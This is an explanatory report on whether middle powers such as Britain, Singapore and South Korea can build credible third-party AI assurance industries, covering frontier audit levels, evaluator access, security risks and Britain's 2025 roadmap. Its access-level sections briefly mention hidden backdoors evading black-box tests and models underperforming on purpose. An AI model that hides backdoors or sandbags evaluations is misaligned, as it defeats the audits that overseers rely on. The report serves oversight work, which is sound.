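# Whether a middle power can build a credible third-party AI assurance industry

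## What AI assurance is and what a credible national industry needs

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. Developers do some of this work on their own products, and companies that use AI do more before putting a system into service. Third-party assurance comes from an assessor that neither makes nor uses the system. Financial auditors and consumer product testers have long done similar work, and several governments now hope firms in their own countries will do it for AI.

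Britain, Singapore and South Korea are each building some version of a third-party AI assurance industry, though the most capable AI comes from other countries. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a think-tank essay on how smaller countries can keep some choice in technology. Why would a country without a leading frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) sell checks on other countries' models? These countries' reasons are easier to judge once it is clear what they would be selling.

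### From a test to a certificate

An evaluation tests what a model or system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. A tester might feed a recruitment tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation operating it. The paper distinguishes evaluation from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

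An audit is a larger task, in which the auditor checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that includes material outsiders cannot see. Test results may be part of that evidence, but a good score cannot show whether the company protects its models from theft or listens to its own safety staff.

Certification is a written statement by an assessor that a product, process, person or organisation meets a standard, though usage varies. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 assurance professionals and experts, reserves the term for individuals who have proved their competence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also applies it to the methods an assessor uses. Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. In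 Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) makes that finding.

Suppose a software company in Leeds sells a tool for ranking job applicants, and a bank in Toronto is considering buying it. The company hires the British Standards Institution (BSI), which offers a service that examines algorithms, models and datasets and measures bias using an international document, ISO/IEC 24027. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) could then examine BSI's staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The bank never sees the training data or meets the testers. It relies on BSI's report because it trusts UKAS's opinion of BSI, and that trust is justified only if Canadian institutions accept UKAS's work as equal to their own accreditor's.

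Parts of that chain are still missing. When the UK government published its roadmap in September 2025, UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Such a certificate would show the bank that the Leeds company has sensible procedures, but not whether the tool marks women down. If the developer were Californian instead, the model and the buyer would both be foreign, and Britain would supply only the middle of the chain.

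Theph​rase "third party" is also used in two senses. Groves and her co-authors apply it only to reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, and call a hired assessor a second party. By that definition, BSI is a second party in the example, since the Leeds company pays it. The UK government uses the term more broadly, to include firms that work for the companies they assess.

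### Three markets under one name

Much of what is called AI assurance is the testing of business applications. The customer is a bank, hospital or employer that wants to know whether a particular system works for its purpose. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, for instance, launched a pilot in February 2025 that paired testing firms with organisations deploying generative AI. Although someone else may own the underlying model, testers can usually get enough access because the customer runs the application and wants the results.

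Certifying management systems is different work. The assessor reads policies and records, interviews managers, and decides whether the organisation meets a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Established certification bodies already do this for quality control and information security, and they can extend it to AI without learning to examine a neural network.

Auditing frontier developers requires much more. Brundage and his co-authors define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Auditors would need secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The amount of access would depend on how much confidence the audit must support, for which they propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their scheme excludes companies that only deploy other people's models.

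Official counts tend to combine these markets. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reported that only 84 of the 524 firms in one British government count specialise in AI assurance. Arguments that rely on such counts can also mix the markets. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes an ecosystem that grew up around Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, and credits that ecosystem with 12,500 jobs. The government's roadmap gives that number for the entire British assurance sector.

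A thriving trade in testing hospital chatbots would not prove that a country can audit the companies behind the underlying models, because the two markets involve different skills, customers and confidential information. But the markets are connected. Brundage and his co-authors argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. A tester in Singapore can examine an application thoroughly, but the assessment will still depend on any parts of the underlying American model that nobody has checked.

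### Which countries count as middle powers

Diplomats have no agreed list of middle powers. In a 2026 paper on AI sovereignty, Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, applies the term to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but aim to influence its development and governance. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, has in mind advanced economies that do not develop their own frontier systems, and names much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada. For assurance, a workable definition is a state with economic and diplomatic weight that does not control a leading frontier developer.

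Control matters because a government that has it can shut other countries out. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the restrictions, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how much other countries depend on American decisions.

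Britain is at the upper edge of the definition of a middle power. It has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which by older measures make it a great power, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent, which has the final say over the company even though British law applies to DeepMind's London offices and staff. AISI also cannot compel any company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Parliament could change that, so the weakness is partly a choice. British ministers seem comfortable calling the country a middle power. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work on AI security with "other middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

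Singapore is a borderline middle power because of its size. *Small States*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the country as a small state. Singapore co-founded the small states' forum at the United Nations in 1992 and has chaired it ever since, and in 2024 its government published an *AI Playbook for Small States*. Yet the Lowy Institute's *Singapore* (2026), part of an Australian ranking of power in Asia, puts it eighth and classes it as a middle power, with government effectiveness at the top of the scale. Both descriptions are fair, but for a country that wants to sell certificates, a reputation for competent administration probably matters more than population. On that basis, Singapore belongs among the middle powers.

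South Korea fits the category for now. It has its own AI developers, but Brookings judges their models to be below the best American and Chinese systems. The country would no longer fit if a Korean company caught up.

### Five conditions

Competence means that assessors can find what is wrong with a system and show buyers that they can. It fails when a firm passes a faulty system because its staff did not know where to look or its tools measured the wrong thing. Both problems already exist. British firms told the government that they struggle to find people with the full mix of skills, from machine learning to law. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

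An independent assessor is free from influence by the company it examines and by any government with a stake in the result. It does not soften findings to keep a client or please a minister. Brundage et al. want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A state that promotes assurance as an export also has a conflict of interest, because its firms could lose their next contract if they judge a large foreign developer harshly.

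Access is what an assessor may see and do. It ranges from sending queries to a released model to inspecting the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), reading internal documents and questioning staff about their decisions. The developer or its government can refuse access. Even querying closed models can cost thousands of dollars, as Dias notes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief on developing economies.

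Recognition means that buyers and regulators abroad accept the result. Without it, a foreign customer may have to commission the same check again at home. Countries with little influence in the bodies that write standards are at a disadvantage, and Dias lists weak representation in international forums among the obstacles facing assessors in poorer countries.

Demand means customers who will pay. It fails when no law requires outside checks and no buyer insists on them, even if everyone agrees they are a good idea. The people Groves and her co-authors interviewed expected regulation and market forces to be the main drivers of a professional industry, at a time when the US and UK governments were both turning towards deregulation.

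The credibility of an assessor's findings depends on its competence, independence and access to the system being assessed. A country could have assessors who meet all three conditions and still have no industry if foreign buyers ignored their certificates or nobody wanted to pay for them. A more worrying possibility is that a country could export many certificates that reveal very little.

### Why governments try, and the main reason for doubt

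Money is the most obvious motive for building an AI assurance industry. The UK government thinks its assurance market could exceed £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, and it expects accreditation based on international standards to help British firms sell abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections of up to $276 billion for the global market by 2030. These forecasts cover the whole assurance field, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier auditor could earn.

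Governments also want their own businesses and public services to use more AI, and they think managers will be more willing to buy a system that someone has checked. This motive applies even if the country never exports assurance services. A hospital in Manchester, for example, can benefit from a British tester whose certificates buyers in Tokyo don't recognise.

A less obvious benefit is influence over standards. AISI publishes a free testing framework called Inspect, which several other national institutes and some independent evaluators already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard tool, which would give Britain continuing influence over how everyone tests. They also think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals with about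 $10 million in funding, similarly lists independent evaluation and neutral verification of agreements as roles that middle powers could play.

Some advocates hope that influence will become leverage. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise middle powers to find chokepoints in the AI supply chain, since these are valuable in almost every future they consider. Assurance is a weak chokepoint at present, because an American developer can do without a British certificate unless a customer or a law requires one. Chipmaking equipment and materials are a stronger one, because the American industry depends on European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers for them.

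The main reason for doubt is that the models, the buyers and the binding rules are mostly abroad. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, but AISI had no legal means of restoring it. The laws that Groves and her co-authors name as incentives for assurance are the European Union's AI Act and a New York City law on automated hiring tools. A middle power outside the EU can train assessors to assess compliance with those laws but has no vote on their content.

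Public purchasing is a middle power's best answer to the shortage of customers. Public authorities in the EU alone buy roughly €2 trillion worth of goods and services a year, according to Brookings, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British state to require domestic assurance for some uses in critical infrastructure. Public buyers could keep application testers in work by making testing a condition of their contracts and opening their own systems to the testers. This would do less for frontier auditing, because a developer in California might decide that a British government contract does not justify showing a British auditor its weights and internal records.

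## What auditing a frontier developer requires

A foreign auditor could do some audits without seeing a developer's weights. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, requires little more than good remote access to the model and some internal documents. At the highest, AAL-4, inspectors could arrive at short notice and run destructive tests on sample chips. A middle power's prospects in this market depend heavily on which level developers will accept.

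### What counts as an audit

In their scheme, a frontier auditor verifies a developer's claims and also judges the developer against laws, industry practice and the company's own policies. If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming very little. In one of their examples, a developer claims only that it thought about safety before release, which an auditor could confirm without anyone learning anything useful.

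An audit must draw on non-public information, so a university team that tests a public chatbot is not auditing it, even if the team finds serious faults. The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out wider economic change, and most of the scheme applies only to models whose weights the developer keeps private.

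Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer might guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a research model with broader permissions and fewer checks. It might loosen a filter the week after the auditor tested it. Or it might protect the product but neglect the servers that store the weights, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. Auditors therefore need to examine computing hardware and how managers make decisions, as well as models.

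### Four levels of assurance

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit covers one system and takes a few weeks, or a few months at most. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The auditor also reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company supplies an organisation chart, some documents about the system and written statements about how it was trained. A few key staff also answer the auditor's questions.

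After this work, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding is modest, because better prompting might have brought out the ability, and because the auditor mostly takes the company's word at this level and might not have been told about other systems. Brundage and his co-authors concede that some professions would not call this an audit. They count the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

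AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and extends to the company's practices. The auditor gets a partial view of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and information about past incidents. The auditor also receives the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe, and interviews people from the safety, security, policy and product teams. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use.

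An AAL-2 auditor could say that it reproduced the company's test results and that the company followed its own release rules for a particular launch. Such an audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. It would probably miss a determined fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not lying.

AAL-3, or high assurance, removes most of the need for that trust. The lead auditor stays for years, may examine any system or decision, has full access to every model, and follows major training runs as they happen. Compute accounting, which compares a company's computing power with its reported use of it, should expose any large undeclared run. The auditor could then state that there are no undeclared runs above an agreed size. This still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

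AAL-4, or very high assurance, assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams would inspect buildings and hardware, rely on logs that reveal tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The teams would have to reach reliable conclusions even against a well-funded attempt to deceive them. Brundage and his co-authors envision uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

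They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice and so requires no new methods. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean those that in the past year have built a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in shared methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They guessed that AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they were very uncertain about both dates.

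AAL-1, the minimum level, is a compromise because it cannot detect deliberate concealment, and one reason to want outside auditors is that developers have a motive to play down problems. Financial auditors already contend with a public that believes a clean audit rules out fraud, though they promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and his co-authors want every report to state its assurance level, but a buyer who sees the word "audited" may not read further.

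### What each kind of access can reveal

Assurance levels, which describe how far readers can trust a conclusion, are separate from access levels, which describe what the evaluator gets to work with. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The similar names make the two scales easy to confuse, but a careless team could have AL3 access and still produce a weak audit.

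At AL1 the evaluator has black-box access, meaning it can send the model inputs and read its outputs. It also gets the chain of thought and a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The developer discloses basic facts, such as the model's standing instructions and the topics excluded from its training data. With this access, the evaluator can find obvious dangers and tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it. But the evaluator can test only a tiny share of possible inputs, and black-box tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

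AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which gives steadier estimates from fewer tests. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data, to bring out abilities that its safety training has hidden. This gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get from the model. The developer also explains how it ran its internal tests, so evaluators can judge their quality.

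AL3 gives evaluators white-box access, which lets them study and alter the signals inside the model as it runs. They also receive full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. They can look for abilities that never show up in ordinary answers, or for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. The evidence for these methods comes from openly released models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, outside evaluators had not tried the methods on a closed model.

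Time matters as much as access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, and all three Access Levels require at least that. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too short even for AL1, whatever else the company gave them. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so a clean result shows mainly that the model has no obvious problem.

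Developers can make up for some limits on an audit. For example, giving evaluators the model's word probabilities partly offsets a short testing period because they need fewer samples. But documents are a poor substitute for deeper access to the model. An evaluator who has read everything about the training data will still struggle to find a well-hidden backdoor through a black-box interface.

### What could leak

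Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the dangers. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers.

They list seven risks. An intruder could steal the model, or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation. Someone could learn enough about the company's methods to build a similar model, tamper with the existing one, or find a way around its safeguards. The other three are familiar from ordinary computer security: accidental exposure, stolen login details, and accounts that still work after the audit ends.

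The security risk depends on the type of access. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest, because an attacker could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Access to the training data would show a rival how the company built the model, though it would not give them the model itself. Permission only to query the model is among the least risky types overall, but querying is still a good way to learn how to defeat the safeguards.

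These ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and few of the report's examples involve evaluators. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model, which the company gave to approved outside researchers in 2023. Its weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. This case strongly supports keeping weights on the developer's own servers. Auditors can still do a great deal without a copy, so it is only a weak argument against outside scrutiny.

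Several arrangements reduce the risk. A controlled interface can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without moving the weights. The developer can share documents on monitored laptops or in a reading room at its offices. Accounts can expire automatically and limit each team member to what the task requires. Hurel and her co-authors add staff screening, records of every session, and contracts that require auditors to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

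The auditor's test questions also need protection, because a developer that can see them can train its model to answer them. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer that keep data private while processing it, could protect both the developer and the auditor. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried them with PySyft, a tool for private evaluations, but only on small systems that Anthropic does not sell.

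Sources also define levels of access differently. Brundage et al. include a model's raw word scores in the black-box package for AAL-1, while Charnock et al. class them as grey-box. The RUSI report uses the three Access Levels but moves the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. An auditor negotiating from abroad would be wise to list each kind of access it needs in the contract rather than ask for a level by name.

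### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, gives the developers' side of the argument in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum accepts that outsiders can confirm a company's results, test its models by different methods and supply expertise it lacks. But it says that outside assessment should complement internal safety work and cannot replace it. It also says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and must first show that they can protect it.

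The report also says that few organisations can do this work securely and well, and that few people combine skill at testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Repeating a company's tests takes time and computing power, and an exact repeat may reveal trade secrets. Charnock and his co-authors add that developers need staff to supervise evaluators, and that the model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer apply to the version on sale.

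Most of these concerns are reasonable, but in the Forum's account developers decide what counts as the minimum, since they choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors look. An auditor who sees only what the company considers relevant is unlikely to find what the company has overlooked, let alone what it has hidden. Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when something looks wrong. Developers could buy AAL-1 audits without giving up much control, but AAL-2 would require them to let an outsider follow the evidence into other parts of the business.

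Newcomers also find it harder to prove that they are secure, because a firm that has never held a developer's secrets has no record of keeping them. Its best substitute is probably a history of similar work, such as testing banks' defences.

### A Seoul auditor and a Californian developer

Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires an audit firm in Seoul, first for an AAL-1 audit of a new model and then for an AAL-2 audit. The firm could do nearly all of the AAL-1 work from Seoul. The AAL-2 audit would probably require several trips, depending on how much the developer was willing to share over a secure remote connection.

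| Task | From Seoul | In San Francisco | What could exclude the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: query the model with filters on and off | Yes, through an API | No need | A US ban on foreign access, or export controls on sensitive outputs |
| AAL-1: read basic documents and interview key staff | Yes, by secure file transfer and video | Helpful but not essential | Failure to meet the developer's security requirements |
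| AAL-2: fine-tune the model and study some of its internals | Yes, if the developer builds a controlled interface | Otherwise, on the company's machines | Staff screening, or export controls on technical details |
| AAL-2: read safety cases, logs and incident records | Partly, on monitored laptops | Probably, for the most sensitive files | Trade-secret terms, or limits on what foreign nationals may see |
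| AAL-2: examine samples of training data | Perhaps, through restricted searches | Probably, for the raw data | Privacy law or trade-secret terms |
| AAL-2: interview staff across the company | Yes, by video | Better, because people talk more freely in person | The developer's refusal |

The most serious legal obstacle may be export control. Brundage and his co-authors note that export controls may limit foreign nationals' access to certain information. If a restriction depends on nationality, a Korean firm could not avoid it by staffing a California office with Koreans. It could hire Americans or subcontract the restricted work to an American firm. But the lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit, so the Korean firm would be signing conclusions based partly on evidence its own staff could not examine.

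The US government could also stop an audit partway through. When it had Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026, any Korean audit of either model under way at the time would presumably have stopped. An AAL-2 audit, which lasts for months, is more likely to be interrupted this way than a three-week AAL-1 audit, which might finish before such an order arrived.

Security clearances could be another barrier. Hurel and her co-authors suggest giving evaluators different access according to their clearance or the scope of the job, but a Korean clearance would help only if the developer agreed to honour it. They also want countries to design compatible rules so that evaluators do not face contradictory requirements across borders.

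South Korea faces an extra difficulty because it has its own AI developers. Charnock and his co-authors warn that evaluators who work for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how between them. A Californian developer might fear that its methods would reach a Korean rival. A Korean audit firm could promise that its auditors would not join a Korean developer for some time after an audit. A firm from a country without AI developers would raise less of this concern.

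Being foreign could help an auditor at AAL-4. Rival governments are unlikely to give each other deep access to their AI companies, so Brundage and his co-authors suggest using independent auditors as intermediaries, possibly with members from several countries. A Korean firm would still have to convince Beijing that it was neutral, which would be difficult because South Korea is an American ally.

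### Staff, computing power and skills

Brundage and his co-authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. If we assume that one specialist costs $25,000 a month including overheads, $1 million would pay eight people for five months, with nothing left for travel or computing.

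A smaller economy can find eight people, and could probably staff the whole market at these prices. If ten developers each bought two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million per audit, they would spend $20 million, enough on the same assumption to employ fewer than 70 specialists worldwide. Actual spending could be several times higher, since $1 million is the low end for AAL-2 and leading developers release models often. It would still be a tiny fraction of the £18.8 billion a year that the UK government hopes its whole assurance market could reach by 2035. Frontier auditing is therefore a poor way for governments to create jobs, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

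An auditor does not need a data centre to test a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's machines. But the auditor depends on the developer to allow enough queries, and evaluators have complained of very low limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and models that change without warning. Local computing power is more useful for training auditors. Auditors in Seoul could use it to practise white-box methods on openly released models, so that they are ready if a closed developer ever permits those methods.

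Expertise is the main shortage. An AAL-2 team needs people who understand model testing, AI safety, information security and corporate governance, and it may also need a biologist or a weapons specialist. Few firms have all of these specialists. Brundage and his co-authors expect lead auditors to hire subcontractors or form consortia, and note that many university researchers already have much of the technical skill. This helps smaller countries, because a good university group could contribute one speciality without its country having to supply the rest.

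Distance from Silicon Valley both helps and hinders recruiting auditors. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine, and the proposed rules would bar anyone with a direct stake in a developer from leading its audit. Specialists in Seoul or Singapore are probably less likely to have that conflict, but they are also less likely to have worked inside a frontier developer and seen how its records and release decisions work in practice.

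A middle power with strong universities and an established security industry could therefore field an AAL-1 team now, and could lead an AAL-2 audit with American partners handling the restricted parts. AAL-3 would be much harder to run from abroad. An auditor who follows training runs and major decisions as they happen would probably need staff in the developer's offices for years, and most of the firm's experienced people would soon be living in California.

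## Britain's assurance market and the 2025 roadmap

In November 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first official survey of Britain's AI assurance market. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people. Together they contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), roughly the value of what firms sell minus the cost of what they buy from other firms. DSIT concluded that Britain's market was larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. In September 2025, it published the roadmap, a plan to help independent assessors grow.

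### Who is in the count

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* summarises the economic analysis the consultancy did for DSIT. The total of 524 companies includes 225 AI developers, 182 diversified businesses that sell assurance among other things, 84 assurance specialists, and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house.

The developers' share may include checks on their own systems, so the 84 specialists are the safest measure of an independent industry. They account for about £360 million of the £1.01 billion, an average of just over £4 million each, and most are small or very small. The diversified firms add few people for their number, since specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 companies, an average of two or three each.

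The count leaves out charities, universities and research organisations because they don't sell commercial services. That makes it a poor guide to frontier work, where non-profits such as METR have done some of the earliest audits.

The UK government also gives a much lower figure in the roadmap, 161 "UK-based assurance firms", and attributes it to the same 2024 survey without explaining the difference. Most likely, 524 is the number of companies that supply the British market and 161 is the number of those based in the country. If so, more than two-thirds of the suppliers are foreign, which is awkward for a government that hopes to export the service.

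Other parts of the count are rough too. DSIT could only estimate that between 47% and 69% of suppliers are in London. It also treats the rise in the number of specialists, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84, as evidence of rapid growth. Some of the increase is probably real, but some may come from a more thorough search, since the earlier study covered the whole AI sector.

### What the forecast requires

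The roadmap projects GVA of over £18.8 billion for 2035. A ministerial statement issued the same day used the more careful wording "as much as £18.8 billion" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ten months earlier, the government's figure was £6.53 billion, which Frontier Economics had calculated by assuming that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its problems persisted.

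The market would have to grow by about 30% a year to go from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035, an 18.6-fold increase in eleven years. To reach the lower forecast, it would have to grow by about 18.5% a year.

| | Past growth continues | Barriers to AI adoption fall |
|---|---|---|
| GVA in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Annual growth from 2024 | 18.5% | 30% |
| GVA in 2030 at that rate | £2.8 billion | £5.0 billion |
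| Workers in 2035, at 2024 output per worker | 81,000 | 234,000 |

The last row is the hardest to believe. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the entire British AI sector employed about 86,000 people that year. Assurance alone would need almost three times as many by 2035, in a field where firms already struggle to recruit. Software could do more of the testing, which would let the market grow with fewer people, but it might also make testing cheaper and reduce the market's value.

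Other comparisons also make £18.8 billion look high. Britain's cyber security assurance market, which DSIT describes as mature, is worth nearly £4 billion. DSIT also estimated that British customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on AI assurance if they bought all they could use. Even the higher figure would bring the market to only about a third of the target, so most of the growth would have to come from businesses using far more AI than they did in 2024.

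Assurance may well grow by 30% a year, which is slow compared with the AI sector, whose GVA doubled between 2023 and 2024 to £11.8 billion. If assurance stayed at its 2024 proportion of the sector, it would reach £18.8 billion when the sector reached about £220 billion. That would be a very large AI sector, though DSIT cites an American forecast that the British AI market will pass $1 trillion by 2035.

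The £18.8 billion forecast is also partly circular. The government promotes assurance as a way to raise AI adoption, but it expects the assurance market to reach that size only if businesses adopt AI widely. Each could reinforce the other, but the forecast is not evidence that assurance will raise adoption. The £6.53 billion forecast is a better basis for planning, although it also extrapolates from five years of a very small market. Industry bodies were still quoting the 2024 estimate in September 2026, by which time the market should have been heading for about £1.7 billion on the faster path and £1.4 billion on the slower one. A new count would help settle which path the market is on.

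### Three ways to vouch for an assessor

A larger market would not help much if buyers could not tell good assessors from bad ones. The government concedes that the quality of the services on sale is unclear. People can already get certificates in AI assurance skills, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them.

The government considered three remedies, which would apply to different parts of, for example, a small Bristol firm that tests triage software for hospitals. Under professional certification, one of the firm's testers would take a course and prove what they had learned. The government groups this with professional registration, in which an industry body adds people to a register after checking their existing skills and experience. Process certification would put a quality mark on one of the firm's methods, such as its way of testing for bias. Accreditation by UKAS would cover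 the whole firm. None of these would certify the triage software, because the government left AI products out of the plan.

The government chose to start with the people who do assurance work. BCS, the professional body for computing, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a recent model, with a common professional standard and recognised specialisms. But the government thought it might be too early for a regulated industry body, so it decided to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and an agreed list of skills. Auditing could then be the first specialism with its own certificate, because it is more mature than the rest of the field.

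Certifying processes was difficult because experts have not agreed on what a good process is. Standards exist for bias audits, performance tests and risk assessments, but they are new and few firms have adopted them. A quality mark might suggest agreement where there is none, and might discourage a firm from switching to a better method. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client, so a mark on one method would be little evidence of the quality of the whole assessment. The government also worried about cost, partly because approval under Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying secure IT products, takes six months to a year on average.

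Accreditation had a similar weakness, because UKAS needs a standard to judge firms against and few were suitable. Assurance firms do such different work that a single set of requirements would be hard to write. The government thought the most practical option for now was to have accredited bodies certify assurance firms' management systems, though this would give little information about the firms' tests.

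### People before firms

There is a good case for starting with people, because the shortage of skilled staff limits everything else, and testers who understand machine learning and the law can switch methods when old ones go out of date. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive and not very practical. A skills framework would also help with accreditation later, since UKAS would struggle to judge a firm's competence without an agreed definition of it.

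Nearly all the assurance professionals Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed about who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. Some also doubted that clients could tell a demanding certificate from one that only looks good.

Experienced auditors may not bother to apply, since they already have clients and a reputation. The certificate could then become a sign that its holder is new to the work. Skills also go out of date quickly, and a general qualification may not prepare someone to assess a trading system or a medical device. Groves and her co-authors recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which would help prepare auditors for specific systems but take longer to build.

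A more serious weakness is that a register of individuals reveals little about the firms that employ them. The Bristol tester could be fully qualified but work for a firm that gets half its income from one maker of triage software. A hospital would not learn this from the tester's certificate, but UKAS would have to consider it, because accreditors assess a firm's impartiality. A code of ethics might require the tester to resist pressure from the boss, but a voluntary code needs someone to enforce it. Two of the people Groves and her co-authors interviewed wanted regulators to do so.

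Starting with professional certification also does the least for exports. The government expects process certification and accreditation to help British firms sell abroad, because both rest on global technical standards. It makes no such claim for professional certification, and foreign buyers have no particular reason to know what a British register is worth.

The government could reduce these problems by working on auditors' skills and the accreditation of firms at the same time. UKAS could accredit firms for narrow tasks with reasonably settled methods, such as some kinds of performance testing, while others worked out what skills a general AI auditor needs. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) lends some support to moving faster on firms, because it calls for certification schemes for assurance providers. That recommendation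 is based partly on interviews with officials and suppliers.

### What the plan has produced

DSIT had promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 but did not publish it until September 2025. The next step came nine months later, in June 2026, when the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, to lay the foundations of the new profession.

BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists founding members that include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has published some of the sharper criticism of certification. No specialist assurance company is on the list. The trade association techUK represents industry through a separate advisory group.

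BCS is a natural choice to lead, but it has an interest in the outcome. It campaigned for a register, it has said the roadmap reflects its members' long-standing recommendations, and professional registration is the sort of service a body like BCS provides. Having UKAS and BSI involved should help keep accreditation and process certification under discussion.

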